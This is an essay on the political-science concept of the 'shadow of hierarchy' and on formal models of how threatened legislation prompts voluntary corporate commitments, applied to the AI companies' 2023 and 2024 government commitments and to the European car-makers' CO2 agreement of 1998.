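# The Threat of Legislation Behind Voluntary AI Commitments

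## What the "shadow of hierarchy" means, and which AI promises it might explain

In political science, the "shadow of hierarchy" is the possibility that a government will impose binding rules, which influences what private parties agree to without such rules. Scholars have applied the idea to recycling by plastics and paper makers, Europe's energy markets, and agreements between unions and employers. They often use it to explain voluntary agreements, which are legally unenforceable promises that firms make to a government, either unilaterally or through negotiation.

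An AI company might promise to let outside experts test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. It could make the same promise when a bill to require such tests has cleared committee and the company's lobbyists expect it to pass, or when nobody in the legislature has drafted anything. Skipping a test while the bill is pending would give its sponsors their best argument. With no bill in sight, the company would risk some bad press if anyone found out.

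Between July 2023 and July 2024, AI companies made promises of roughly this kind to governments in Washington, Ottawa, London and Seoul. The theory that might explain them is much older and began with German civil servants.

### Where the phrase comes from

In the 1970s the political scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf studied how West Germany's federal ministries made policy. *ガバナンス・ネットワークと｢ヒエラルキーの影｣* (Kazama 風間, 2021), a Japanese survey of the shadow of hierarchy and its critics, traces the idea to that study. Although a ministry is formally a chain of command, Mayntz and Scharpf found that its departments mostly bargained with one another, because a minister who had to settle every dispute in person would never get a policy out. Each department knew that the other could take the dispute to a superior they shared, and had a fair idea of what that superior would back. Ministry leaders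 passed political wishes down, and departments passed up information about what was technically feasible. The departments tended to reach a decision close to the one the minister would have imposed, with less time and argument. Scharpf later compared the minister's unused authority to a "fleet in being", a fleet that constrains the enemy without leaving port.

Scharpf then extended the idea from the ministry to the state's dealings with society. Kazama dates the phrase to a 1993 paper, but it already appears in Scharpf's (1991) lecture on what the state could still do at the century's end, *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*, as "Verhandlungen im Schatten der Hierarchie" (negotiations in the shadow of hierarchy). He meant talks in which the state could decide alone if it had to, but badly wants an agreement, out of political caution or because it lacks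 information.

The prospect of an imposed decision affects negotiations even though that decision may be worse for everyone involved, including the state. A party that holds out for a better deal may end up with a decree instead, so holding out is no longer a good strategy, and people who propose workable solutions have more influence. Scharpf's example was the European Communities, where ministers kept deciding unanimously after member governments made it possible to outvote a minority in the Council of Ministers, but in time they reached decisions faster.

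As Kazama reports it, Scharpf argued in his 1997 book that a state that can command still has reason to bargain, because command has two built-in weaknesses. People at the top depend on subordinates who control what information they pass on, and nothing guarantees that those who give the orders want what is good for the public. Bargaining under a threat is meant to get the firms' knowledge without giving up the state's leverage. Scharpf's example was German environmental policy, in which the government prefers industry's own rules to law with penalties as long as those rules work, and reserves strict legislation for when they fail.

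### What counts as hierarchy

In writing on industry, "hierarchy" means the state's power to make binding decisions. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, used it for the legislative and executive decisions that steer government action at the national and European level. Eckert and Héritier (2007) added court rulings. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, identified what these have in common, which is the capacity to impose a decision on people who oppose it, backed by coercion. This capacity casts a shadow when a government holds it without using it, and Börzel noted that a government can choose not to use it while it argues and bargains.

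The most familiar form is the legislative threat, a signal, explicit or implied, that adverse law will follow unless firms change their conduct. Héritier and Lehmkuhl allow for inducements as well, but threats dominate the case studies. They also stress that a threat is a matter of probability. Firms ask how likely the legislators are to go through with it, and what the law would look like if they did. (Economists and legal scholars have turned those questions into formal conditions, which the next section sets out.)

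The main difficulty with the theory is that governments and firms have opposing incentives to enter such a bargain. Börzel argues that the better a government is at imposing rules, the more reason firms have to offer a deal and the less reason the government has to accept one. A weak government would gladly accept, but firms have little to fear from it, and it risks capture by a stronger industry. Good voluntary agreements are therefore least likely in the places that need them most.

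Annette Töller, in a 2017 article on the pharmaceutical industry that Kazama discusses, turned this into an objection to the whole idea. She argues that the shadow metaphor assumes an all-powerful state that can step in whenever it likes. In practice, governments tend to ask for promises because they cannot pass a law, and firms can work this out. She credits social pressure instead, because consumers, journalists and campaigners can damage a firm's reputation without parliament's help. Kazama largely sides with the critics. He observes that theorists start from the premise that the state can no longer command a complex society, then rely on that same state's threats to make self-regulation work.

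The objection is good, but its strength depends on why the government prefers a deal. If it lacks the votes to pass a law, the threat is empty, and asking for a promise reveals this. If it has the votes but lacks the knowledge to write a sensible rule, the threat is real, and firms may fear a clumsy law more than a careful one. Scharpf's definition fits the second case much better than the first. Both explanations seem plausible for AI, and they have opposite implications for whether the threat of legislation explains the promises.

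*Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) argued that private rule-making can succeed even without a strong shadow of hierarchy, because "functional equivalents" sometimes replace it. Börzel's list of these includes the fear of disorder, pressure from foreign states or international bodies, market incentives and the norms of a community. A kept promise is therefore not enough to show that a firm feared legislation, since the firm may have kept it because its customers cared.

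### From private codes to shared rule-making

Héritier and Lehmkuhl separate three arrangements by how far the state is involved:

- In self-regulation, firms and other non-legislative bodies make policy without politicians intervening, perhaps with an outside certifier to check on them.
- In regulated self-regulation, private parties make the rules inside a framework that legislation sets.
- In co-regulation, public and private bodies write the rules together.

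Voluntary agreements appear in two categories of this scheme. An industry's own agreement is an example of self-regulation, while one that public authorities acknowledge is an example of regulated self-regulation, even if the promises are worded identically.

Börzel uses a longer scale. At one end, the state regulates alone. Next, firms lobby the state, or sit on its committees and are consulted. Co-regulation comes further along, as does delegation, in which the state hands a task such as standard-setting to a private body. Private self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy follows, and voluntary agreements are again the example. After that, a government adopts privately made rules as its own, as when it extends a wage agreement between unions and employers to a whole sector. At the far end, private parties regulate themselves with no public involvement, which Börzel thinks is rare even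 as a concept.

On this scale the AI promises belong with voluntary agreements, since governments solicited and announced them. But the name of that step assumes a threat of legislation, and whether there was one is in dispute. A government can host a signing ceremony without having a law to threaten anybody with, and Börzel's scale has no obvious place for that case.

### Making a promise and keeping it

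According to the theory, firms need a threat both to make a promise (the signing stage) and to keep it afterward (the delivery stage).

Börzel gives the reasoning for both. Negotiating is expensive, and firms, unlike governments, have no duty to provide public goods. Left alone, they will not pay for talks whose outcome they may dislike. When a government might impose a rule, a firm instead compares the agreement with the law it would otherwise get. Once firms have signed, the problem is keeping them to the agreement. Suppose ten companies promise costly safety work so that parliament leaves the industry alone. Each company pays the full cost of its own work, which barely changes the odds of a law, so each is tempted to free ride by leaving the others to bear the cost. Trade associations can rarely punish members who do this, but a government that might still step in can.

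Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, asked separately whether voluntary agreements need a shadow of hierarchy to emerge and whether they need one to be effective. They found that the threat of legislation prompted the agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. The shadow was weak while the agreements were being carried out, and market incentives explained why one sector did better than the other.

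The gap between the stages is more or less built in. Firms sign so that a legislature won't propose or pass a law, and if they succeed, the bill goes away. To revive the threat, somebody has to find a sponsor, committee time and a majority again, and firms know how long that takes. Kazama, drawing on later work by Héritier and Lehmkuhl, adds that the threat also decays more gradually, because once the arrangement is routine, officials stop following what the firms do and lose the knowledge they would need to check on them. A threat that was strong enough to get a signature can therefore be far too weak two years later to make firms keep their promises.

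Héritier and Lehmkuhl borrow remedies from the theory of delegation, which studies how a principal (here the government) keeps control of an agent (here the industry). Officials can check constantly (political scientists call this "police patrols"), rely on outsiders to raise the alarm, or threaten legislation again. One of their hypotheses is that the government will have less control in more technically complex fields. AI is close to the worst case, since in 2023 the companies knew far more about their models than any ministry did.

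When Héritier and Lehmkuhl assess whether self-regulation performs well, they count decisions and the first measures to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff, but not the long-term effect on behaviour. By that standard, a company that publishes a policy and hires a team has performed, even if it ignores the policy at its next product launch. A finding that self-regulation "works" in this sense therefore doesn't show that it changes behaviour in the long term.

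### The AI promises of 2023 and 2024

Four sets of promises matter here.

| Promise | Date | Companies | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises on testing, security, openness and research |
| | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same eight |
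| | 26 July 2024 | Apple | The same eight |
| Canada's voluntary code | 27 September 2023 | Mostly Canadian organisations, among them BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus | Measures for developers and managers of advanced generative AI |
| Bletchley testing arrangements | 2 November 2023 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Work with governments on testing new models before and after release |
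| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Publish a policy on severe risks, with limits the company will not cross |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on their public conduct, treats the 2023 White House commitments as the first major ones that top AI companies made to governments. It also lists a G7 code of conduct and separate 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

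The eight White House promises vary a good deal in how much they ask. The companies said they would:

1. test models before release, with both staff and outside experts trying to make them misbehave;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft;
4. make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws;
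5. develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. publish what their models can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large public problems, such as disease and climate change.

Several of these promises applied only to models more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023. The companies also said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so the text allowed for the possibility of a law. Officials and company executives negotiated the text with no public deliberation and no authority from Congress, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. The Biden administration's executive order on AI ended with the change of president, but the promises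 remained in place, at least formally, because nobody withdrew them.

The Canadian government drafted the text and invited organisations to sign. The code's six headings are accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. The government presented it as a stopgap while an AI bill was before Parliament. Of the four, it most closely matches the first half of the testing example, a promise made while a bill is pending.

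The Bletchley arrangements are the hardest to define because the companies signed nothing. At the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government issued a chair's statement. It recorded a shared view among the companies and a group of governments, including the United States and the European Union, that governments had a role in testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. The statement did not specify which models a company had to hand over, when, or what would happen if a test went badly.

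The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the follow-up summit, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them, and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Participation was voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, among them Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

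## Formal models: when a threat of law makes firms promise, and when it makes them deliver

Economists and legal scholars have modeled the shadow of hierarchy as a game between a government that could legislate and firms that would prefer it didn't. Most of the models date from the 1990s and 2000s and concern pollution, because polluters were then signing hundreds of voluntary agreements. In these models a firm chooses how much pollution to cut, but the same reasoning applies to anything that costs a firm money and benefits the public, such as months of safety testing before a release. The models give fairly similar explanations of why firms sign, but they differ on whether a more likely law produces a bigger promise. Few of them cover whether the firm keeps its promise.

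### What makes a threat believable

Guy Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) draws on ten case studies to describe how legislators get their way without legislating. The threats he describes, to banks, industries and universities among others, imply that the legislator will hold the law back if the target complies. A threat has to be conditional to be of much use, because firms that expect the law whatever they do gain little by complying early.

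Halfteck classifies threats by how openly legislators make them. An explicit threat states the demand and the consequence. Legislators can make an implicit threat by holding a hearing or drafting a bill, without stating the threat. Firms can also respond to an anticipatory threat, changing their conduct because they expect legislators to act.

For any of these to work, firms have to believe that the legislator would really try to pass the law (the credibility condition) and that the law, once proposed, is likely enough to pass (the effectiveness condition). Trying takes time and uses up favours, so once a firm has refused, the legislator may prefer to drop the matter, and the firm can foresee this. Halfteck takes remedies from game theory: the legislator can commit herself beforehand, build a reputation for following through, or be angry enough to legislate at a loss. A sincere sponsor in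 a hostile chamber meets only the first condition. Because both conditions depend on what firms believe, a bluff can work, and a real majority may have no effect on firms that underestimate it.

### The most a firm will promise

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the American economists Segerson and Miceli modeled how the likelihood of a law affects the voluntary target a firm will accept. A regulator and a firm negotiate over the target, and if they fail to agree, a law follows with probability r. The firm will accept any target that costs it no more than r times what the law would cost it. The regulator will accept any target that does at least as much good as it can expect from holding out for the law.

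Suppose, for illustration, that cutting pollution by z costs a firm z², that each unit cut is worth 1 to the public, and that the law would require a cut of 0.5, the best level for society. Complying with the law would cost the firm 0.25. If the law has an even chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is 0.125, so it will promise a cut of up to about 0.35 to avoid the law (0.35² is about 0.125). The regulator expects a net benefit of 0.125 from that chance of a law, and a certain cut of about 0.15 would give her as much. Any cut between 0.15 and 0.35 leaves both better off. The range exists because costs rise faster than the size of the cut, so a certain cut of 0.25 costs the firm half as much as an even chance of having to cut 0.5.

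Bargaining power decides where in the range the regulator and the firm settle. A regulator who can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 0.35, while a firm that can make such an offer concedes only 0.15. If r rises to 0.9, the range becomes 0.34 to 0.47. A regulator with little bargaining power and a 0.9 chance of legislation therefore does about as well as one with full bargaining power and an even chance.

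For a single firm, Segerson and Miceli found that some agreement always makes both the firm and the regulator better off, and that the cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the best level for society, but this isn't guaranteed. Their model assumes that once the two sides agree, the regulator gives up the law and the firm makes the cut.

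### Why a likelier law can reduce effort

Policy advice has mostly followed this logic. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) quote an academic survey and an OECD report that both link good results to a threat that firms take seriously. They then build a model in which a stronger threat can make firms do less.

This model has no negotiation. An industry first chooses a level of voluntary effort, V, which it cannot undo. A campaign group observes V and decides whether to pay k, the cost of a political campaign. If it campaigns, the regulator proposes a law requiring M, which passes with probability r. The group's expected gain from campaigning is r(M − V), so it does not campaign if V is at least M − k/r. The industry therefore chooses either V = M − k/r or V = 0, because any effort in between would add to the industry's costs without stopping the campaign.

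With the same costs as before (z² for the industry, a law of 0.5) and a campaign that costs the group 0.05, the industry's best choice changes with r as follows:

| Chance that the law passes (r) | Effort that keeps campaigners at home | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
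| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.44 |

Below r = 0.1, even a complete victory would not justify a campaign, so the campaigners do nothing and the industry can ignore them. Just above 0.1, the industry makes the small effort needed to deter them. Between about 0.17 and 0.75, deterring them would take a large effort while the law is still far from certain, so the industry does nothing and risks the law passing. Above 0.75, the industry does almost as much as the law would require. The campaigners accept slightly less than the law would give them because they avoid having to campaign.

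The odd result in the middle arises because Lyon and Maxwell's campaigners cannot commit to stopping. At r = 0.5, a campaign is worth 0.20 to the group after its costs, and the industry would accept a guaranteed cut of up to 0.35 to avoid the gamble of a campaign. A deal for any cut between those figures would suit both. But if the industry cut 0.3, the group could still gain 0.10 by campaigning for the rest, at a cost of 0.05, so it would campaign. The industry foresees this and does nothing. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a more likely law brings a bigger cut because the regulator can call off the law.

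Voluntary effort is therefore a poor measure of how much firms fear a law. An industry that does nothing when a law is fairly likely may be saving its money to fight it. The public is not necessarily worse off, since at r = 0.5 the law gives it an average cut of 0.25, more than the 0.17 that the industry volunteers at r = 0.15.

The range of probabilities in which the industry does nothing shrinks as campaigning becomes more costly, because campaigners are then easier to satisfy. With these numbers, the range disappears once k passes about 0.074, and the industry then forestalls the law at every probability that worries it.

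Lyon and Maxwell argue that some American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in 2004, although the Bush administration had flatly rejected mandatory limits, because firms do not know how determined campaigners are. When r = 0.08, the industry does nothing if it knows that a campaign costs 0.05. But suppose the cost is equally likely to be 0.035, 0.05 or 0.065. At 0.035 the group would campaign, and this risk gives the industry an expected loss of about 0.0067. An effort of 0.06 removes the risk at a cost of about 0.0039, so the industry makes it. A distant threat can thus produce some effort, though with these numbers the effort is tiny compared with what the law would require.

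### Signing to buy time

Both models assume that the promised cut happens. Matthieu Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption because almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding. In his model, a firm makes a promise, B, and then decides whether to keep it. If it doesn't, the regulator asks the legislature for a law, and the firm lobbies to weaken it.

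Breaking the promise therefore costs the firm two things, C(L) to comply with the eventual law L, and x(L) to lobby. Both costs fall in the future, so the firm multiplies them by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, which is low if it cares little about the future. It keeps the promise only if

C(B) ≤ d[C(L) + x(L)].

Glachant derives the law from the motives of a legislator who puts weight w on public welfare and 1 − w on campaign contributions. The firm pays her just enough to make a weaker law as attractive to her as the one that is best for society. If a cut of B costs B²/2, the best cut is 1, and the law passed after lobbying requires a cut of w. Compliance and lobbying together cost the firm w/2. By the condition above, the largest promise worth keeping is therefore √(dw).

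| Legislator's weight on public welfare (w) | Law after lobbying | Largest promise that a patient firm keeps (d = 0.9) | Largest promise that an impatient firm keeps (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

When d is greater than w, the firm will keep a promise stricter than the law, because the promise also spares it from lobbying. Voluntary agreements therefore look most attractive where the legislature is easy to lobby. But the firm promises less there, because the punishment for breaking the promise is the weak law that lobbying produces.

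The discount factor d depends on how long a law would take to bind, as well as on the firm's character. If a firm discounts the future by 10% a year and expects a law to take seven years to bind, its d is about 0.48. If w is 0.5, the largest promise it keeps is 0.49, slightly less than the law. Firms therefore keep smaller promises when legislatures are slow, even if everyone is sure that the law would eventually come.

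The decision to sign is different. A firm that signs and then breaks its promise faces the same law it would have faced by refusing, but later, which always costs it less. Glachant proves that the firm in his model will therefore sign anything. Suppose that w is 0.5 and the regulator asks for the ideal cut of 1. Keeping that promise would cost 0.5, while the law and the lobbying together would cost 0.25, so no firm would keep it. Yet a firm with d = 0.3 gains 0.175 by signing, purely from the delay. In this model a signature is no evidence that the firm means to deliver, and the least patient firms gain the most from signing.

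The regulator knows this but cannot see how patient a given firm is. Suppose she knows only that d lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and that w is again 0.5. The largest promise that every such firm would keep is 0.39, with a net benefit to the public of about 0.31. She could ask for more and hope the firm is patient, but the rising risk of a broken promise outweighs the gain. The law would bring a net benefit of 0.375, so she should legislate. Glachant advises using voluntary agreements selectively, depending on the sector and lobbyists' influence. He probably understates their value a little, because he counts a broken promise as worth nothing to the public, even though the law then follows.

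Glachant's model makes the generous assumption that whenever a firm breaks its promise, the regulator returns to the legislature and the legislature acts, however long ago the deal was made. If the chance of that is only one in four, the expected punishment falls to a quarter and the largest promise worth keeping halves, from 0.67 to about 0.34 for the patient firm at w = 0.5. This is why the political scientists' worry that the threat fades once firms have signed also matters in the models. When a firm decides whether to deliver, it compares the cost with the threat at that time, not the threat that made it sign.

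### Volunteering early

Firms can also try to weaken the threat before anyone asks them for a promise. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, add a first move in which the firm cuts some pollution on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement, and if the talks fail, she asks the legislature for a law. The more work she does for the law, such as gathering evidence and answering industry's objections, the more likely it is to pass.

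She puts less effort into the bill if the firm has already made part of the cut, because the law would then add less. Suppose the costs are those in the Segerson and Miceli example, and a probability r of passing the law costs her r²/4. If the firm makes no early cut, she works until r reaches 0.5. If it first makes a cut of 0.1, a fifth of what the law would require, she stops at 0.32.

The weaker threat then reduces what the regulator can negotiate. Without the early cut, a regulator with all the bargaining power could have got a promise of 0.35. After it, she can get only 0.29, including the 0.1 the firm has already cut, so the public ends up with less because the firm volunteered.

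A firm facing a weak negotiator has no reason to cut early. An early cut also improves the regulator's position if the talks fail, since she keeps it whether or not the bill passes. With these numbers, the least she would accept rises from 0.07 to 0.13. Fleckinger and Glachant find that the firm therefore volunteers early only when the regulator's bargaining power is above a certain level.

In their model, early effort harms the public when an agreement follows, such as the one the European Commission negotiated with car-makers over CO2. If the government goes straight to legislation without trying to negotiate, early effort helps the public, because some of the cut survives even if the bill fails. The harm also disappears if the regulator's work affects how strict the law is but not whether it passes. The result is more fragile than Glachant's condition for keeping a promise, but it gives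 a reason to ask what companies had already published, and when, before officials invited them to sign anything.

### Leaving the cost to others

The models so far have a single firm, or an industry that acts as one, facing the government. When there are several firms, each is tempted to free ride on the others' efforts. Customers who like clean products don't create this problem, because they reward only the firm that sells them. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018), a review of the theory and evidence, treats threats separately from financial incentives because threats raise issues that the incentives do not.

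Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate free riding with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns 100. The government wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 units and will otherwise impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would leave each firm with 64. If both volunteer, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one does, it has to cut all 4 units and earns 84, while the other cuts nothing and earns 100.

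If the other firm volunteers, a firm earns more by sitting out (100 rather than 96). If the other firm sits out, it earns more by volunteering alone (84 rather than 64). The stable outcome is that one firm makes all the cuts and the other free rides. The government still meets its target, but the cuts cost more in total than under the tax, because the fourth unit a single firm cuts is much more expensive than the second. With a tougher target of 12 units, the lone volunteer would earn 36, the same as under the tax, so it becomes just as stable for neither firm to volunteer.

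Dawson and Segerson extend this to larger industries and generally find that some firms meet the target on behalf of the rest. The result depends on three conditions that would be hard to meet with an AI promise: the tax is certain if the firms miss the target, everyone can calculate total emissions, and each participating firm knows that the industry would miss the target without it.

*The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* models a market with few sellers and finds that firms will not form an agreement when all of them share equally in its benefits, unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry. If signatories benefit more than outsiders, an agreement can form, but only with a minimum number of participants. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, finds that the firm with the most aggressive attitude to environmental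 control essentially determines the outcome for all firms.

Communication among firms may help. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, found in laboratory experiments that results depended critically on the severity of the threatened tax and on whether participants could communicate. Firms in the same trade association can communicate easily.

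### Threats as a substitute for rules

The models assume that a government may threaten, and Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argues that it sometimes should. *Agency Threats* (Wu 2011) is about regulatory agencies, which can often carry out a threat themselves, whereas a legislator needs a majority. Wu thinks warning letters, official speeches and private meetings suit fast-moving industries, where the facts are unclear and still changing. A formal rule made at that point rests on guesses and may last for years. If the agency waits, the industry settles its habits and business models without public input. He concedes that informal methods are much harder to justify in a mature industry.

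One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms. Powell told internet providers to respect four user freedoms, including the freedom to use the applications of their choice. When Madison River, a small telephone company, allegedly blocked internet calls, the commission opened an investigation. In less than a month, the company had signed a settlement and paid $15,000.

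Jerry Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, thinks this example counts against Wu's argument. He argues that agencies need not choose between making a rule and doing nothing, because they can hold inquiries and workshops, and American law allows emergency rules. Wu defends threats on the ground that regulators know little about a fast-moving industry. Brito replies that a regulator who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to demand the right conduct, and will make more mistakes if demands are easy to make. He adds that Wu's only test of a threat's success is whether the target obeyed, so nothing limits what agencies may ask for.

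Brito compares the practice to a protection racket and gives the example of a start-up that sold small magnetic balls as a desk toy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission threatened the start-up after reports that children had swallowed such magnets and suffered intestinal blockages. He blames those threats for driving the company out of business.

The argument that officials know too little is strong against a threat that dictates conduct, as Powell's did. It is weaker when officials name a problem and let firms, which know their own products, choose the remedy. According to Halfteck, one advantage of threats is that firms reveal information when they bargain to avoid a law. But officials must still check the remedy, and they lack the knowledge for that too.

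Madison River doesn't fit the formal models well either. Brito points out that courts repeatedly found that the commission lacked the authority to impose rules like Powell's, so the threat had little legal basis, but the company gave in anyway. Fighting an investigation would probably have cost it more than $15,000, and the models count only the cost of the law and of lobbying against it. A large company with a legal department might have fought.

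Despite his interest in legislative threats, Halfteck comes fairly close to Brito's view. A legislator who gets her way by threat changes policy without a majority and leaves the president no bill to veto and the courts no statute to review. Halfteck concludes that in the long run these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. He would prefer legislatures to pass a law that specifies outcomes or risks, takes effect after a delay, and expires under stated conditions. Such a law would also remove most doubts about credibility, because the legislature would already have voted.

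### What to look for in a real case

The models suggest five features to check before crediting a threat with a promise or with its delivery.

- Likelihood means the chance that firms gave the law at the time, and the best evidence is what they did in private: what they spent on lobbying, and what they told investors. Bills and committee votes come next, and speeches last. A rough figure is more useful than a yes or no, because Lyon and Maxwell's industry volunteers at 15% and at 90% but does nothing at 50%.
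- Severity is the cost of the threatened law compared with the cost of the promise. If the draft law merely copied what firms had already offered, they had little to fear from it apart from penalties. If it would have stopped a profitable product, even a small chance of passage could matter.
- Conditionality depends on whether the person asking for the promise could hold back the law. A minister with a parliamentary majority can usually offer that. A president who needs Congress cannot offer it with the same confidence, and has even less say over what state legislatures do.
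- Monitoring is the government's ability to notice a broken promise. Glachant's regulator always notices, and tonnes of CO2 are at least countable. A promise to "give priority" to some kind of research can fail for years without anyone being able to prove it.
- Persistence is whether the law was still a live possibility when the promise fell due. The dates usually settle this: when the firms signed, when they had to deliver, and when the bill died, the government changed or the responsible officials moved on.

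## The European car-makers' CO2 agreement, 1998 to 2009

In July 1998, Europe's car-makers promised the European Commission, the EU's executive, that by 2008 the average new car they sold in the EU would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre (g/km), down from 186 in 1995. Officials had threatened a law if the industry refused, and they later put in writing that they would propose one if it fell short. The average in 2008 was 152 g/km, and in 2009 the EU replaced the promise with a regulation that fines each manufacturer separately.

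This is a good case for testing the models because anyone can check a target in grams, and the Commission could hold back a law, since only it can propose EU laws. The evidence of what the firms thought in private is also unusually direct. For *Beyond Voluntary* (2025), the historian Alice Milor used the archives of the French car-maker PSA Peugeot Citroën. They include letters between chief executives, minutes of meetings with officials, and papers from the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA), which made the promise. Earlier accounts relied on interviews and published reports. PSA's archives give only the industry's side, and the public archives on the talks are still closed.

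### Failed taxes and national pledges

In March 1991 Germany's environment minister announced that average fuel consumption would fall to 5 litres per 100 kilometres, or about 120 g/km of CO2, by 2005. EU environment ministers took up the figure in 1994 and asked the Commission to study it. Within the Commission, the environment department wanted taxes or penalties, while the industry department, under the former German minister Martin Bangemann, wanted to work with the car-makers.

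In 1992 the environment department proposed adding a CO2 element to annual road taxes. Member governments, above all Britain's, rejected the idea because they did not want the EU to gain power over taxation. The car-producing countries also did not want to discourage people from replacing their cars. A second tax proposal failed in May 1995.

These defeats gave the car-makers little reason to think that other kinds of law would fail. EU taxes need the agreement of every member government, but technical standards for cars do not. The EU already limited other exhaust pollutants by directive (a law that member states must put into effect), and the European Parliament had influenced those limits in the late 1980s. The car-makers began to make pledges.

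| Who | When | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| ACEA | October 1991 | Cut of 10% between 1993 and 2005 |
| VDA, the German car-makers' association | March 1995 | Cut of 25% between 1990 and 2005 |
| ACEA | 1995 | Cut of 15% by 2005, for use in private talks only |
| PSA and Renault | September 1996 | 150 g/km by 2005 |
| Volvo | 1997 | Cut of 25% between 1990 and 2005 |
| Fiat | 1997 | 145 g/km by 2005, if diesels reached 40% of sales |

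Some of these pledges required very little. PSA's cars already averaged 153 g/km and Renault's 160, so the French pledge meant cuts of 2% and 6%. The German car-makers measured their cuts from 1990, when their emissions peaked. According to Milor, the companies designed most of the pledges to influence future EU rules. ACEA's minutes on the 15% figure say that members should use it only in face-to-face lobbying, to persuade officials that the industry could do no more. The pledges resemble the early effort in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, except that the car-makers offered promises, while the firm in the model makes actual cuts.

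### Small cars, large cars and two departments

A percentage cut and a common limit in grams per kilometre favoured different companies. In 1995 PSA's average car emitted 153 g/km, Volkswagen's 175, Daimler-Benz's 209 and Porsche's 270. A 25% cut would have left Porsche at about 203 and taken PSA down to 115. A common limit of 150 would have required a cut of 2% from PSA and 44% from Porsche. The VDA therefore argued for a percentage cut, and PSA and Renault for a limit in grams. Milor thinks that the size of the cars mattered more than nationality, since Volkswagen's interests were often closer to PSA's than to Porsche's.

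The Commission formally asked ACEA for a proposal in May 1996. In June the ministers set the strategy's overall goal at 120 g/km by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. ACEA was unenthusiastic, and its president asked whether national agreements would be better. In October Bangemann, the industry commissioner, told an ACEA delegation that he would reconsider the ministers' figure if the industry could show that it was technically impossible. Published documents do not mention this offer.

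The environment department was still arguing for higher transport prices and less traffic growth. The car-makers saw this as a threat to sales and preferred to deal with Bangemann. In 1997 ACEA offered him a target of 155 g/km by 2005, and its chief executives secretly agreed how to divide the reductions. Makers of ordinary cars would reach 150 g/km, while Porsche, Daimler-Benz, Volvo and BMW would each make a 15% cut.

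The Commission rejected the offer as "business as usual" at best. ACEA had also used an outdated laboratory test. The new test, in force since January 1997, gave readings about 9% higher for the same cars, so 155 on the old test was about 169 on the new one. All later figures here use the new test. In October the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, warned that if the talks failed, EU legislators would divide up the target for the industry.

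The industry then split openly in front of the Commission. The VDA, acting on its own, offered officials a choice between a 25% cut and 120 g/km. It insisted that they monitor only the industry's collective progress, because it feared a system that would single out "black sheep" and fine them. Someone at Ford leaked the VDA's paper, and a senior PSA executive called it a betrayal.

### Accepting the lesser evil

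Pressure grew in December 1997, when the EU took on new climate commitments at Kyoto and governments set March 1998 as the deadline for an agreement. If there was none by then, the Commission was to propose a directive quickly. PSA's Brussels office warned its headquarters that others would then decide for the industry, and that Parliament favoured 90 g/km.

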